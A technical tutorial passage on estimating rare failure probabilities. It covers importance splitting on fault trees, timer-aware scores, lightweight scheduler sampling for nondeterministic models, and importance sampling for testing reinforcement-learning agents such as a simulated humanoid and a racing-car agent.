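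Observers show how far a run has progressed, but the user still writes the score, using the observers' counters and the model's variables. Choosing the levels also took some trial and error. In a model of ten dependent counters with scores from 0 to 99, evenly spaced levels produced no failing runs until the last two were only about 5 apart. Jegourel and colleagues settled on 80, 90, 95 and 99.

### Scores from the model

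*Automated compositional importance splitting* (Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns, 2019) derives the score automatically from the model and the formula. The basic idea is to search backwards from the failure states to find each state's distance, which is the smallest number of transitions from it to failure. The score is the largest distance minus the current state's distance. For the hazard count, this score is the count itself.

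Simulation is meant to avoid searching the whole state space, so the tool searches each component separately. For example, twenty hazard counts have 10¹⁹ joint states but only 180 local ones. The tool then combines the local scores according to the structure of the failure condition.

Suppose a system fails when its pump is broken and its battery is empty. The pump goes from new to worn to broken, so its local score runs from 0 to 2. The battery drains in six steps and scores from 0 to 6. For an "and", each part brings failure closer, so the scores should be added. But a plain sum would count the battery too heavily, because it happens to have more steps. In their work on fault trees, Budde and colleagues first divide each score by its maximum, then add the results and multiply by 6, the least common multiple of 2 and 6, to get whole numbers:

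| Pump | Battery | Plain sum | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | Full | 1 | 3 |
| New | Half empty | 3 | 3 |
| New | Empty | 6 | 6 |
| Broken | Half empty | 5 | 9 |
| Broken | Empty | 8 | 12 |

The plain sum ranks a new pump with an empty battery above a broken pump with a half-empty one, and normalising the scores reverses this order. For an "or", where one broken part is enough, the combined score is the larger of the two normalised scores. If any k of several parts must fail, the combined score is the sum of the k largest normalised scores.

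Some failures also depend on order. A "priority and" gate fails only if its left input fails before its right one. The right input therefore adds to the score if the left input has already failed, and subtracts from it otherwise.

These scores count steps and ignore how likely each step is. If the battery drains within hours and the pump wears out once in ten years, a system with a worn pump and a full battery is far closer to failure than one with a new pump and a half-empty battery, but both score 3.

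### Choosing levels and splitting factors

The tool estimates probabilities from pilot runs and uses them to choose which scores become levels and how many copies to make at each. In the Expected Success method, it starts N short runs from the lowest score. If K runs reach the next score and K is less than half of N, that score becomes a level. The tool then makes N/K copies there, rounded up, so that about one copy on average will reach the following level. It repeats this from the next score.

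For the hazard count with 1,000 pilot runs, about 111 runs get through in most stages, so the method usually chooses 9 or 10 copies, close to the ideal of nine. But pilot runs can't fix a bad ranking, because they only determine where to split along the scores that the tool already has.

Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns found that RESTART with Expected Success was the most reliable of the combinations they tried and performed very well for requirements with a definite end. Long-run quantities were difficult for every combination.

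### Results on repairable fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures combine, through gates such as "and" and "or", to make the whole system fail. Budde and colleagues tested their scores on 26 fault trees with repairable components, whose failure and repair times followed distributions such as the uniform, normal and Weibull. The largest tree, a model of railway signal cabinets, had about 7 × 10⁷³ states.

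They gave every method the same computing time and compared the average widths of ten 95 percent intervals. The table shows three versions of one tree, with RESTART making two-way splits:

| Unavailability | Time per experiment | Plain simulation | RESTART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 minutes | ±8% | ±7% |
| 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 minutes | ±25% | ±13% |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 hours | no result in ten experiments | ±19%, in five of ten experiments |

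The same pattern held for the other trees. Plain simulation was competitive for the least reliable systems and fell behind once the unavailability dropped to about 10⁻⁵.

The interval in the last row may be much too narrow. If the other five experiments saw no failures, half of all estimates are 0, so the other half must average 2p for the method to be unbiased. The standard deviation is then at least p, which makes the true relative error of one experiment at least 100 percent, while an interval of ±19 percent implies about 10 percent. Budde and colleagues also dropped outliers when they averaged the estimates to get the reference values in the first column, which can make those values too low.

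Expected Success gave mildly good results for the unavailability of two systems, but no usable interval for the others or for any test of failure before a deadline. Most of its splitting factors were either too small for the copies to reach the next level or so large that they wasted time. Using one fixed number everywhere worked better, but the best number varied. With fixed effort, 16 runs per level did best on one standard benchmark, and 8 and 12 on another.

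### When the timers decide

The age of a component with an exponential lifetime does not affect how much longer it is likely to last. With other distributions, two states with the same working components can have very different chances of failure because the components' ages differ. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a backup power supply. The grid fails after 18 to 20 time units, the backup fails after 9.8 to 12, and replacing the backup takes at most 0.1. The system goes down only if the grid fails while the backup is being replaced.

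For the system to fail from its starting state, the backup has to fail, return to service and fail again, and the grid must then go down within 0.1 time units. A score based on the components alone puts the starting state only two events from failure, the backup failing and then the grid, even though the grid can't fail that early.

To find this out automatically, the tool searches backwards through state classes. A state class is a set of states with the same component status, together with limits on the remaining times of the timers and on the differences between them. For the backup supply, the search finds these classes, starting nearest to failure:

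1. The backup is under repair, and the grid has at most 0.1 left.
2. Both work, and the grid will outlast the backup by at most 0.1.
3. The backup is under repair, and the grid has between 9.8 and 12.2 left.
4. Both work, and the grid will outlast the backup by between 9.8 and 12.2.

At the start, the grid always outlasts the backup by at least 6, so no starting state is in the second class. The fourth class contains about 1.8 percent of starting states, and these are four events from failure. If the simulator draws 9.9 for the backup and 18.4 for the grid, the shortest path to failure takes 14 events.

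Dengler and colleagues tested the method on a tree in which four components must fail in a set order within 1,248 time units, which takes ten events. Plain simulation for 30 hours put the probability at about 5.2 × 10⁻⁷. They then ran each method once for 30 minutes:

| Method | Estimate (× 10⁻⁷) | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1.8 ± 3.6 | 5.4 million |
| Splitting, timers ignored | 7.1 ± 7.0 | 321,000 |
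| Splitting with timers, search depth 6 | 5.2 ± 2.0 | 333,000 |
| Depth 10 | 4.3 ± 1.4 | 335,000 |
| Depth 18 | 5.3 ± 1.8 | 227,000 |
| Depth 22 | 11 ± 4.6 | 152,000 |

Using the timers made the interval up to five times narrower than splitting without them. Searching further back than the ten events that matter added levels that took time without helping, and at depth 22 the interval did not contain the reference value. One experiment per method is weak evidence, and Dengler and colleagues note that they designed the tree to show the effect. They also say that their normal intervals are unsound. The sound intervals they considered were nearly the same width whether or not any failures occurred in the simulation.

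### Redrawing the timers

A simulator normally draws a timer's value when the timer starts, so in the backup example 98 percent of runs start on a long route to failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) lets the simulator redraw the remaining times after each event, given how long each timer has already run. This doesn't bias the estimate, because the new value has the same distribution as the old one. The score then uses the shortest route to failure that any redraw could allow. Every run now starts four events from failure, and the first event separates the runs. If the backup fails at time 9.9, three events remain, while a failure at 11.5 leaves 13.

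The second addition is a timer for the deadline. If the system can no longer fail in the time left, the simulator drops the run. With a deadline of 21 in the backup example, this also reduces the number of state classes from 97 to 43.

The taxonomy orders the scores by how much information they use. It also proves that if the timers have no upper limits and the simulator redraws them, knowing the order in which they will run out adds nothing, because a redraw can produce any order. The score that ignores timers is then just as good and takes less compute.

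The experiments covered the tree from 2025, a larger tree whose timers have no upper limits, and two queues in a row. The table shows the half-width of the 95 percent interval relative to the estimate after 20 minutes, for fixed effort with 15 runs per level:

| Score | 2025 tree | Larger tree | Queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain simulation) | 25% | no failures | 114% |
| Timers ignored | 26% | 148% | 39% |
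| Timers ignored, redrawing | 15% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Timers used | 5.7% | 83% | 6.9% |
| Timers used, redrawing | 1.2% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Timers and deadline used, hopeless runs dropped | 0.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| All of these | 0.6% | 4.4% | 1.8% |

On the larger tree, redrawing made the two scores almost equally good, as expected from the theorem. On the 2025 tree, redrawing cut the number of runs from 7.2 million to 2.1 million, but it was still worthwhile because the share of runs that ended in failure rose from 0.09 to 4.5 percent. On the queues, redrawing didn't help once the simulator was dropping hopeless runs.

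Narrow intervals can still miss the true value. For the larger tree, fixed effort with the deadline gave (2.7 ± 0.08) × 10⁻⁸, while RESTART, with the same score and two-way splits, gave (3.2 ± 0.14) × 10⁻⁸. These intervals don't overlap, so at least one is wrong. The reference value of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ can't show which, because it comes from 12 hours of plain simulation, which at the speed of the shorter runs would have produced only about 14 failures.

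### What an automatic score can't ensure

A poor automatic score, like any other, leaves the estimate unbiased but can keep it far from p for any feasible number of runs.

For example, the system with three A units and one B unit fails if B is down or all three A units are down, so the fault tree rules give a score equal to the number of broken A units, or 3 if B is broken. This score follows the system's logic exactly, but 99 percent of failures happen because B fails first, which raises the score from 0 to 3 in one step. The levels at 1 and 2 only help with the remaining 1 percent.

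With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 runs per level, only 28 percent of experiments have at least one run in which B fails first. In the other 72 percent, the estimate is typically either 0 or about a hundred times too low.

Timers can cause the same problem, because the simulator draws a timer's value in one step, even when the value is extreme. Dengler and colleagues conclude that splitting can't reliably handle failures that depend on such a value, and suggest importance sampling instead.

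## What if some choices in the model have no probabilities?

Simulation needs a probability for every step, but many models leave some out. An opponent, such as a computer virus, may choose which machine to attack next. Two programs may run side by side with no rule about which acts first. Or the designer may not know how an operator or a neighbouring machine will behave. Computer scientists call these unresolved choices nondeterminism, and a scheduler is a rule that resolves them. Once a scheduler is fixed, the model is a Markov chain again and all the earlier methods apply.

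The failure probability now depends on the scheduler. A safety requirement has to hold whatever the opponent or operator does, so the relevant number is the largest failure probability that any scheduler can produce.

Suppose an operator sets the speed of the hazard machine, and nobody knows how the operator decides. The count rises with probability 0.05 at the slow speed and 0.30 at the fast one. With two speeds at each of seven counts, there are 2⁷ = 128 schedulers that choose by the count alone. Some of the possible results are:

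| How the operator chooses | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Always slow | 1.06 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A coin flip at every step | 1.52 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Slow at a count of 7, otherwise fast | 2.99 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Always fast | 1.52 × 10⁻³ |

The worst case is 1.52 × 10⁻³, over a million times the best. If the model is small enough, a numerical model checker computes the worst case by value iteration, setting each state's value to the largest among its actions.

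### Why a coin flip can hide the worst case

Many statistical model checkers accept models in which some choices have no probabilities, and make those choices at random. *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events* (Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2020) names PRISM and UPPAAL SMC as examples. The result is only certain to lie between the best and worst cases. For the hazard machine, the coin flip gives one hundredth of the worst-case value.

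The difference can be far larger. Suppose that at each step an operator either shuts a machine down or keeps it running. Shutting it down ends the run safely. Keeping it running causes a failure with probability one in a million and otherwise changes nothing. If the operator decides by coin flip, the average run lasts two steps and about one run in a million fails, so 10,000 runs will almost certainly all be safe. But if the operator always keeps the machine running, it eventually fails with probability 1.

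The coin flip fails here because it makes a new choice each time the run returns to the same state. To simulate a real scheduler, the simulator must make the same choice there every time. The obvious way is to store a table with one entry per state, but for large models that table can be too big to store.

### Storing a scheduler as an integer

Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013), in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, found a way to avoid the table. They represent a scheduler by a single integer and compute its choices when the simulation needs them. The method, now known as lightweight scheduler sampling, relies on a hash function, which turns any string of bits into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same string. It works as follows:

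1. Draw an integer at random to identify the scheduler.
2. In a state with k possible actions, join the bits of the integer to the bits of the state and hash the result.
3. Divide the hash by k. The remainder, from 0 to k − 1, determines the action.
4. Draw the chance events from a separate random number generator, with fresh numbers for every run.

A given integer always gives the same action in the same state, so an analyst can simulate one scheduler thousands of times while storing only that integer. A different integer gives an unrelated set of actions.

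If the choices had their own random number generator, restarted from the same seed in every run, the third choice of every run would use the same random number, whatever state the run had reached. Legay and colleagues point out that such choices can't depend on the state, so this method couldn't produce most schedulers.

The hash can also include the history of the run. The program updates it at each step from the previous hash and the new state, so the history takes no extra memory. Some requirements need this, because the worst scheduler may have to act differently on two visits to the same state. For the probability of eventually reaching failure in a model with finitely many states, the present state is enough, and including the history can make the worst scheduler harder to find. In the example with the warning light, half of all integers keep the machine running if the hash uses only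 the state. If the hash includes the history, each choice is like a new coin flip, and practically every scheduler soon shuts the machine down.

An analyst can also hash only the part of the state that the opponent can see. This excludes schedulers that need information a real opponent doesn't have.

### How many schedulers to sample

Let g be the share of all schedulers that come close to the worst case. Then the chance that m random schedulers include at least one of them is

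1 − (1 − g)^m

If g is 1/1000, then m = 1,000 schedulers give a 63 percent chance. For a 95 percent chance, (0.999)^m must fall to 0.05, which takes 2,995 schedulers. The calculation is the same as for clean runs in plain simulation, with about 3/g schedulers in place of 3/p runs.

The number of schedulers in the model doesn't appear in the formula, but g often shrinks as the model grows. The worst of the hazard machine's 128 schedulers is the one that is always fast. The next worst fails only a fifth as often, so it takes 382 samples to have a 95 percent chance of finding the worst one. If the machine failed at a count of 20 instead of 8, there would be 19 choices to get right, and the same chance of finding the worst of 524,288 schedulers would take about 1.6 million samples.

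Worse, there may be more schedulers than integers to identify them. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses 32-bit integers, which can identify about 4.3 billion schedulers, while a model with 100 two-way choices has about 10³⁰ schedulers.

### Discarding the weak schedulers

Each sampled scheduler also needs runs of its own, and most schedulers aren't worth many. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, separate two kinds of rarity: near-worst schedulers may be rare, and failures may be rare even under those schedulers. If the analyst tries M schedulers with N runs each, the chance that a near-worst scheduler appears and fails at least once is at least

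(1 − (1 − g)^M) × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

where p is the failure probability under such a scheduler. If both g and p are 1/1000, a million runs divided into 1,000 schedulers with 1,000 runs each give 0.63 × 0.63, or 40 percent. To raise both factors to 95 percent takes nine million runs.

Their smart sampling algorithm first explores, then concentrates its runs on the schedulers that matter. With a budget of one million runs per round, it would treat the hazard machine like this:

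1. Try 1,000 schedulers with 1,000 runs each. About eight of them are always fast, and the highest number of failures for any scheduler is typically three or four. If it is four, the first guess at the worst case is 0.004.
2. Draw new schedulers and give each one 1/0.004 = 250 runs, which allows 4,000 schedulers. Keep those that fail at least once. About 27 remain, and about ten of these are always fast.
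3. Divide the next million runs among the survivors, which gives each about 37,000. Discard the worse half and repeat. The always-fast schedulers now fail about 56 times each and the others at most about 11 times, so the ranking is clear.

The estimates for the surviving schedulers reach a precision of 10 percent after about six million runs in total. Reaching that precision for 382 schedulers from the start would take 97 million runs.

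On a model of a wireless network protocol, D'Argenio and colleagues needed 1.2 million runs for each estimate, compared with 270 million for the earlier method, which tested 4,000 schedulers equally. They also estimated the minimum probability that six tourists following a protocol meet within a time limit. This model has 5 × 10¹⁶ states, but the exact answers are known from smaller versions. For two time limits, the exact answers are 0.5 and 0.75, and the estimates were 0.496 and 0.745.

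The algorithm did worse on a self-stabilising protocol, where the estimates missed the true extremes by more than the stated error. Extreme schedulers can be so rare that the first sample contains none, and later rounds can only choose among the schedulers already found.

### What a sampled scheduler proves

The worst scheduler fails at least as often as any sampled one, so a valid lower confidence limit on a sampled scheduler's failure probability is also a lower limit on the worst case. If that limit is above the permitted failure probability, the system is unsafe, and an engineer can replay the failures using the scheduler's integer. Resolving the choices by coin flip also gives a valid lower limit. For the hazard machine this limit is 1.52 × 10⁻⁵, which refutes a requirement of one in a million.

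The method can't prove a system safe, because a worse scheduler may exist outside the sample. D'Argenio and colleagues showed in 2025 that the same problem affects requirements with several objectives, and they call it a fundamental limitation of sampling with constant memory. An analyst who knew g could overcome this limitation, but they note that finding g essentially means solving the original problem.

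After sampling 2,995 schedulers at random, an analyst can still say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one scheduler in 1,000 is worse than the worst one in the sample, ignoring the error in estimating each scheduler's probability. This helps little against an opponent, who doesn't pick a scheduler at random.

Even the lower limit needs a correction when the analyst compares many schedulers. Suppose 1,000 schedulers all have a failure probability of one in a million, the requirement is at most two in a million, and each scheduler gets 10,000 runs. By chance, about ten schedulers will have one failure each. Their estimates will be 10⁻⁴, and their 95 percent Clopper–Pearson intervals will start at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. This is above the requirement, so without a correction the analyst would almost certainly declare a safe system unsafe.

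The Šidák correction solves this by requiring more confidence for each scheduler. To be 95 percent confident that all 1,000 intervals are right, each needs a confidence of 0.95^(1/1000), or 99.995 percent. The intervals with one failure then start at 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, and the false alarm disappears. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error of 5 percent equally among the schedulers, gives nearly the same figure.

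The number of runs needed per scheduler grows only with the logarithm of the number of schedulers. For an absolute error of 0.01 at 99 percent confidence, a single scheduler needs about 26,500 runs, while 4,000 schedulers need 67,937 runs each.

The analyst can also choose the scheduler that does worst in one set of runs and estimate its failure probability from a fresh set. This estimate needs no correction because it concerns a single scheduler chosen beforehand. In the example above, 10,000 fresh runs would contain no failure 99 percent of the time.

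### Rare failures under rare schedulers

The statistical model checker modes, which Budde and colleagues describe in a 2020 paper, combines scheduler sampling with importance splitting. It derives one importance function from the model, uses it for all schedulers, and runs a separate splitting simulation for each sampled integer, which identifies a scheduler. Copied runs keep the integer, so they continue under the same scheduler.

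For a first test without rare events, they used a wireless protocol for three stations, in which an adversary decides when one of the links drops messages. The model is small enough for exact checking. The probability that the protocol fails within four rounds lies between 0.028 and 0.472, depending on the adversary:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| 100 schedulers | 0.041 | 0.363 |
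| 1,000 schedulers | 0.033 | 0.383 |

Trying ten times as many schedulers closed less than a fifth of the remaining gap to the worst case. An analyst who didn't know the exact answer might have thought the small change meant the search was nearly finished.

The second test is a redundant database with a single repairer, who must decide which broken component to fix next. The system is down when R processors of one type, R controllers of one type or R disks in one cluster are broken, so a higher R means more redundancy. Each run starts with one disk, one processor and one controller broken, and fails if the system goes down before they are repaired. Budde and colleagues sampled 20 repair strategies. The table shows the centres of their 95 percent intervals, which extend about 10 percent to either side, and the time taken on a cluster with 240 simulation threads.

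| R | Best strategy found | Coin flip | Worst strategy found | Time with plain simulation | Time with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 181 s | 26 s |
| 4 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | over an hour | 221 s |
| 5 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | over an hour | 3,072 s |

For R = 4 and R = 5, the worst strategy found fails two to three times as often as the best, a difference much larger than the width of the intervals. These intervals rely on the normal approximation and have the weaknesses described earlier.

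The true range is probably wider. Twenty samples have only a 64 percent chance of including at least one of the worst 5 percent of strategies, and an 18 percent chance of including one of the worst 1 percent. Hashing also makes an unrelated choice in every state, so a random sample is very unlikely to contain a consistent rule such as "always fix disks first." Reijsbergen and colleagues compared such rules directly on another database system and found a sevenfold difference. A search that learns from earlier runs could look for them, as adversarial testing of learned agents does.

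Importance sampling can help with rare failures too. In *Estimating Rewards & Rare Events in Nondeterministic Systems*, Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2015) simulate every scheduler under altered probabilities that make failure common, so that a few runs can reveal a bad one. They calculate that this makes near-worst schedulers easier to find by a factor of about 1/p. They tested it on a virus that spreads through a network and chooses its own targets. Each attack succeeds with probability 0.01, which the altered model raises to 0.5. The probability of infection falls from about 10⁻³ towards 10⁻¹⁹ as the time limit shortens. Each estimate was limited to 10,000 runs per round, in most cases orders of magnitude fewer than plain simulation needs to produce a single infection.

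This doesn't make bad schedulers any more common in the sample, so it removes only one of the two rarities. The ranking also depends on the weights. If the altered model suppresses the worst scheduler's main route to failure, the estimate for that scheduler will usually be too low and the algorithm will probably discard it. Legay and colleagues accept that standard confidence bounds don't apply here. They use the weighted runs to find the scheduler, and other methods can then estimate its failure probability.

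### When the probabilities exist but nobody knows them

In other models, the next state is random, but the analyst doesn't know the transition probabilities. The usual approach is to run simulations and count the transitions, compute a confidence interval for each probability, and solve the model for the best and worst values that these intervals allow. The analyst repeats these steps until the two values are close enough.

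Unlike scheduler sampling, this method can give an upper limit on the worst case, because its last step covers every scheduler. But it has to store the model's transitions, so it loses the main advantage of simulation. Kueffner and colleagues merge the three steps using their confidence sequences. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

The effect of an unknown probability depends on why failure is rare. The hazard machine fails rarely because several ordinary events have to combine. Suppose the analyst doesn't know the probability of a rise under the fixed policy, but has shown that it lies between 0.09 and 0.11 at every count. Solving the chain for both ends of this range, which requires no observed failures, puts p between 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ and 3.9 × 10⁻⁷.

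Narrowing each probability that far takes a few thousand observations at each count. If the simulator can start at any count, that means tens of thousands of steps. If every run has to start at 1, it takes billions of runs, because only one in 598,000 reaches a count of 7. Kueffner and colleagues fix the starting state but let the learner choose the actions. On the hazard machine, a learner that always picks "fast" on the way to 7 gets there once in 282 runs. Within a few million runs, it can observe both speeds there and then calculate the result for the real policy.

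A single rare transition, such as the power surge (probability 9 × 10⁻⁷), is harder. If the analyst knows that a surge is possible but not how likely it is, they need at least 3.7 million runs to show that its probability is below one in a million, just as in plain simulation.

If the analyst doesn't know that surges exist, no number of runs can rule them out. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 otherwise, and a finite series of tails can't show which is true. The standard remedy is to assume a minimum for every nonzero transition probability. With a minimum of 9 × 10⁻⁷, low enough to allow for the surge, the learner needs about 3.3 million observations of each action in each state for 95 percent confidence that it hasn't missed a given transition there.

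In importance sampling, the same uncertainty affects the weights. In 2018, Jegourel and colleagues extended the method to interval Markov chains, which give an interval in place of each exact probability, and reported promising results on several case studies. The altered probabilities don't depend on the unknown ones, so one set of runs can be reweighted for every chain the intervals allow. In the swapped hazard chain, a run that climbs straight from 1 to 8 has a weight of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ if the true probability of a rise is 0.09 and 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ if it is 0.11.

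This range can be very wide for a rare transition. If a million observations contain one power surge, the 95 percent interval for its probability extends from 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁶. The weight of a run with a surge is proportional to that probability, so its contribution to p is uncertain by a factor of about 220. Only more observations of the real system can narrow this range, not more simulation under the altered model.

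## How are learned agents tested for failures they almost never show?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The agent, usually a neural network, acts in a simulator and becomes more likely to choose actions that earn more reward. Plain simulation works on such a policy, but the faster methods have less information to use. A neural network has no guarded commands whose rates an analyst could multiply, and a physics simulator rarely comes with a table of transition probabilities. Gross and Spieker could do exact checks of trained policies because they had an explicit MDP for each environment.

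Runs are also slow. A simulated run in the humanoid experiment below took about 2.5 seconds, and a trial on real hardware takes far longer. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that evaluations of robot manipulation are often limited to 10 to 60 trials. Sixty trials without a failure show only that p is below 5 percent.

A learned agent's failures often depend on the starting condition, such as the shape of a track or a robot's initial pose. This helps testers because generating a starting condition takes almost no computation, while the run that follows takes much more. If a fast function could identify the dangerous starting conditions, testers could use most of their runs on those.

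### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind built a failure predictor f(x), which estimates the probability that an agent fails from starting condition x. The tester chooses x but does not control the remaining randomness, which comes from the agent and its environment.

Training the predictor on the finished agent is impractical because failures are so rare. One agent tested by Uesato and colleagues, a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 runs, and its whole training had taken only about 275,000. They used the training records instead, in which earlier and weaker versions of the agent fail more often, but left out the early part of training, when the agent fails constantly. Each record contains the starting condition, the outcome, how far training had progressed and how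 much random noise the agent added to its actions. The predictor learns from all these versions, and the tester then sets the progress and noise inputs to match the final agent.

This works best if the failure probability is the difficulty of the start multiplied by the weakness of the version. A version that fails 100 times as often then provides 100 times as many examples of difficult starts. The weakness of the final version remains hard to learn, but it multiplies every prediction by the same constant, which cancels in both uses of the predictor.

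The simpler use is to search for a failure. The program draws 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails.

The other use is to estimate p by importance sampling:

1. Draw a starting condition x from the original distribution.
2. Keep x with probability √f(x). Otherwise, draw again.
3. Run the agent from x. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
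4. After N runs, divide the total by N and multiply by the average of √f over a large number of starts from the original distribution.

The last step takes little compute because it uses only the predictor. Apart from the small error in that average, the estimate is unbiased for any predictor that stays above zero wherever the agent can fail.

### Why the square root

Let P(x) be the original probability of a start and q(x) its altered probability. A failing run from x has weight P(x)/q(x), and a run from x fails with probability f(x). The average of (z · L)² is therefore

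Σ q(x) · f(x) · (P(x)/q(x))² = Σ P(x)² · f(x)/q(x)

The best q minimises this sum while its values add up to 1. Moving a little probability towards a start x lowers the sum at the rate P(x)² · f(x)/q(x)². At the minimum, this rate must be the same for every start, or a further move would help. Hence

q(x) is proportional to P(x) · √f(x)

If the start alone determines the outcome, f is always 0 or 1, so √f equals f and the rule gives the zero-variance measure. If the outcome is random, sampling in proportion to f gives a failing run the weight p/f(x), which is largest for the starts that fail least often. When every start can fail, the average of (z · L)² is then exactly p, the same as for plain simulation.

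For example, suppose one start in 100 is hard and leads to failure 1 percent of the time, while the others lead to failure once in 50,000 runs. Then the overall failure probability p is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the easy starts contribute about a sixth of it.

| Sampling rule | Share of runs from hard starts | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 1% | 835,000 |
| In proportion to f | 83% | 835,000 |
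| In proportion to √f | 18% | 205,000 |

The middle rule works for the hard starts, but with 10,000 runs it almost never includes a failure from an easy start, so its estimate is usually about a sixth too low.

Even the best rule reduces the number of runs by only a factor of four here, because it controls how a run begins but not what happens afterwards. The hazard machine always starts with one hazard, so it would need just as many runs with a perfect predictor.

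Uesato and colleagues also allow exponents other than ½. A larger exponent may work better if the predictor overestimates failure, and a smaller one if it underestimates it.

### The driving and humanoid experiments

In the driving experiment, an agent steers a car in a racing simulator and fails if the car hits a wall. Twelve numbers describe the shape of the track. In the humanoid experiment, the agent controls a body with 21 joint movements and fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. The starting pose comes from a collection of about 60 million.

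| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find one failure, predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate p within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate p within a factor of 3, predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The upper two rows are medians over five trained agents. The lower two show how many runs are needed for the estimate to fall between p/3 and 3p in 95 percent of repetitions. Uesato and colleagues measured the true p separately, with 5 million plain runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

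Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours on average with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing would need over 300,000 runs, more than it took to train the agent, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall. With fewer runs, a tester would probably conclude that the agent never falls.

They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing selected. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so the last version would have been a poor choice.

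The accuracy test that Uesato and colleagues ran could reveal missed failures only if they made up more than two thirds of the failure probability p. An estimate that always missed half of p would still lie between p/3 and 3p, the range the test accepts. Uesato and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their accurate estimates. They argue that the predictor reaches all kinds of failure, since badly undersampling one kind would make the variance very large.

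The agents are from 2018 and small by current standards. Later work still uses a learned guide but mostly applies it at every step of a run, which also helps when the starting condition doesn't decide the outcome.

### When the predictor scores a real failure near zero

The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in the same ways as the final one. Some evidence suggests that they do not fail from exactly the same starts. When Uesato and colleagues replayed the starts that had caused failures in training, one of the five humanoid agents survived all of them but still fell from other poses. The predictor did better because it generalises to similar starts, but it can't predict a kind of failure that no earlier version had.

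Suppose a humanoid can fall from two types of starting pose. It leans forward in 1 percent of starting poses and falls from 1 percent of these. Its legs are crossed in another 0.1 percent, and it falls from 10 percent of these. Each type contributes 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, so p is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Earlier versions fell only from leaning poses, so the predictor correctly scores those at 0.01 but scores all others at 10⁻⁸.

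With 5,000 runs, the square-root rule produces about 45 falls from leaning poses. In 96 percent of experiments it produces no falls from crossed legs, so the estimate is about 10⁻⁴, with an interval of roughly ±30 percent that excludes the true value. In the other 4 percent, a single fall from crossed legs makes the estimate more than ten times too high. This is again the problem of missed routes to failure, caused here by the learned predictor.

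For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used a failure predictor that compares a pose with the 32 most similar poses in the training records. If none is close, the prediction moves towards ½, so unfamiliar poses get many test runs. This helps if a pose such as crossed legs never appeared in training, but not if earlier versions of the agent handled it well and the final version lost the skill.

The standard remedy is defensive mixing, which draws some of the runs from the original distribution. If 20 percent of the runs are drawn this way, the number of leaning falls drops by only about a fifth, but falls from crossed legs are still rare. It takes 110,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, compared with 330,000 without mixing and 30,000 with plain simulation. Mixing limits how much worse than plain simulation the method can be, but the original budget of 5,000 runs would probably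 still miss these falls.

Uesato and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard of running plain simulation in parallel, which doubles the computation. The tester reports the plain estimate if it includes at least several failures, and the predictor's estimate otherwise. This protects against errors when p is large enough for plain simulation to work on its own. In the example, 5,000 plain runs contain one failure on average, so the tester would usually report the predictor's estimate, which is half of p.

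### Methods that find failures without estimating p

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A method can do very well at one of the first two without giving a usable estimate of that probability.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure. The learning algorithm controls disturbances in the environment, such as the manoeuvres of other pilots. At each step it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward, so the sum of these rewards rises with the probability of the whole sequence. It also receives a bonus if the run ends in failure, or a penalty that grows with the distance by which the run missed failure. If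 the algorithm cannot observe the simulator's state, it can choose the simulator's random seeds instead, because replaying the same seeds reproduces the same run.

On the hazard count, the method would look for seven rises in a row. The probability of that path is a valid lower limit on p, but it is only about half of p. In models with continuous disturbances, a single path has a probability density rather than a probability, so it doesn't provide even a lower limit.

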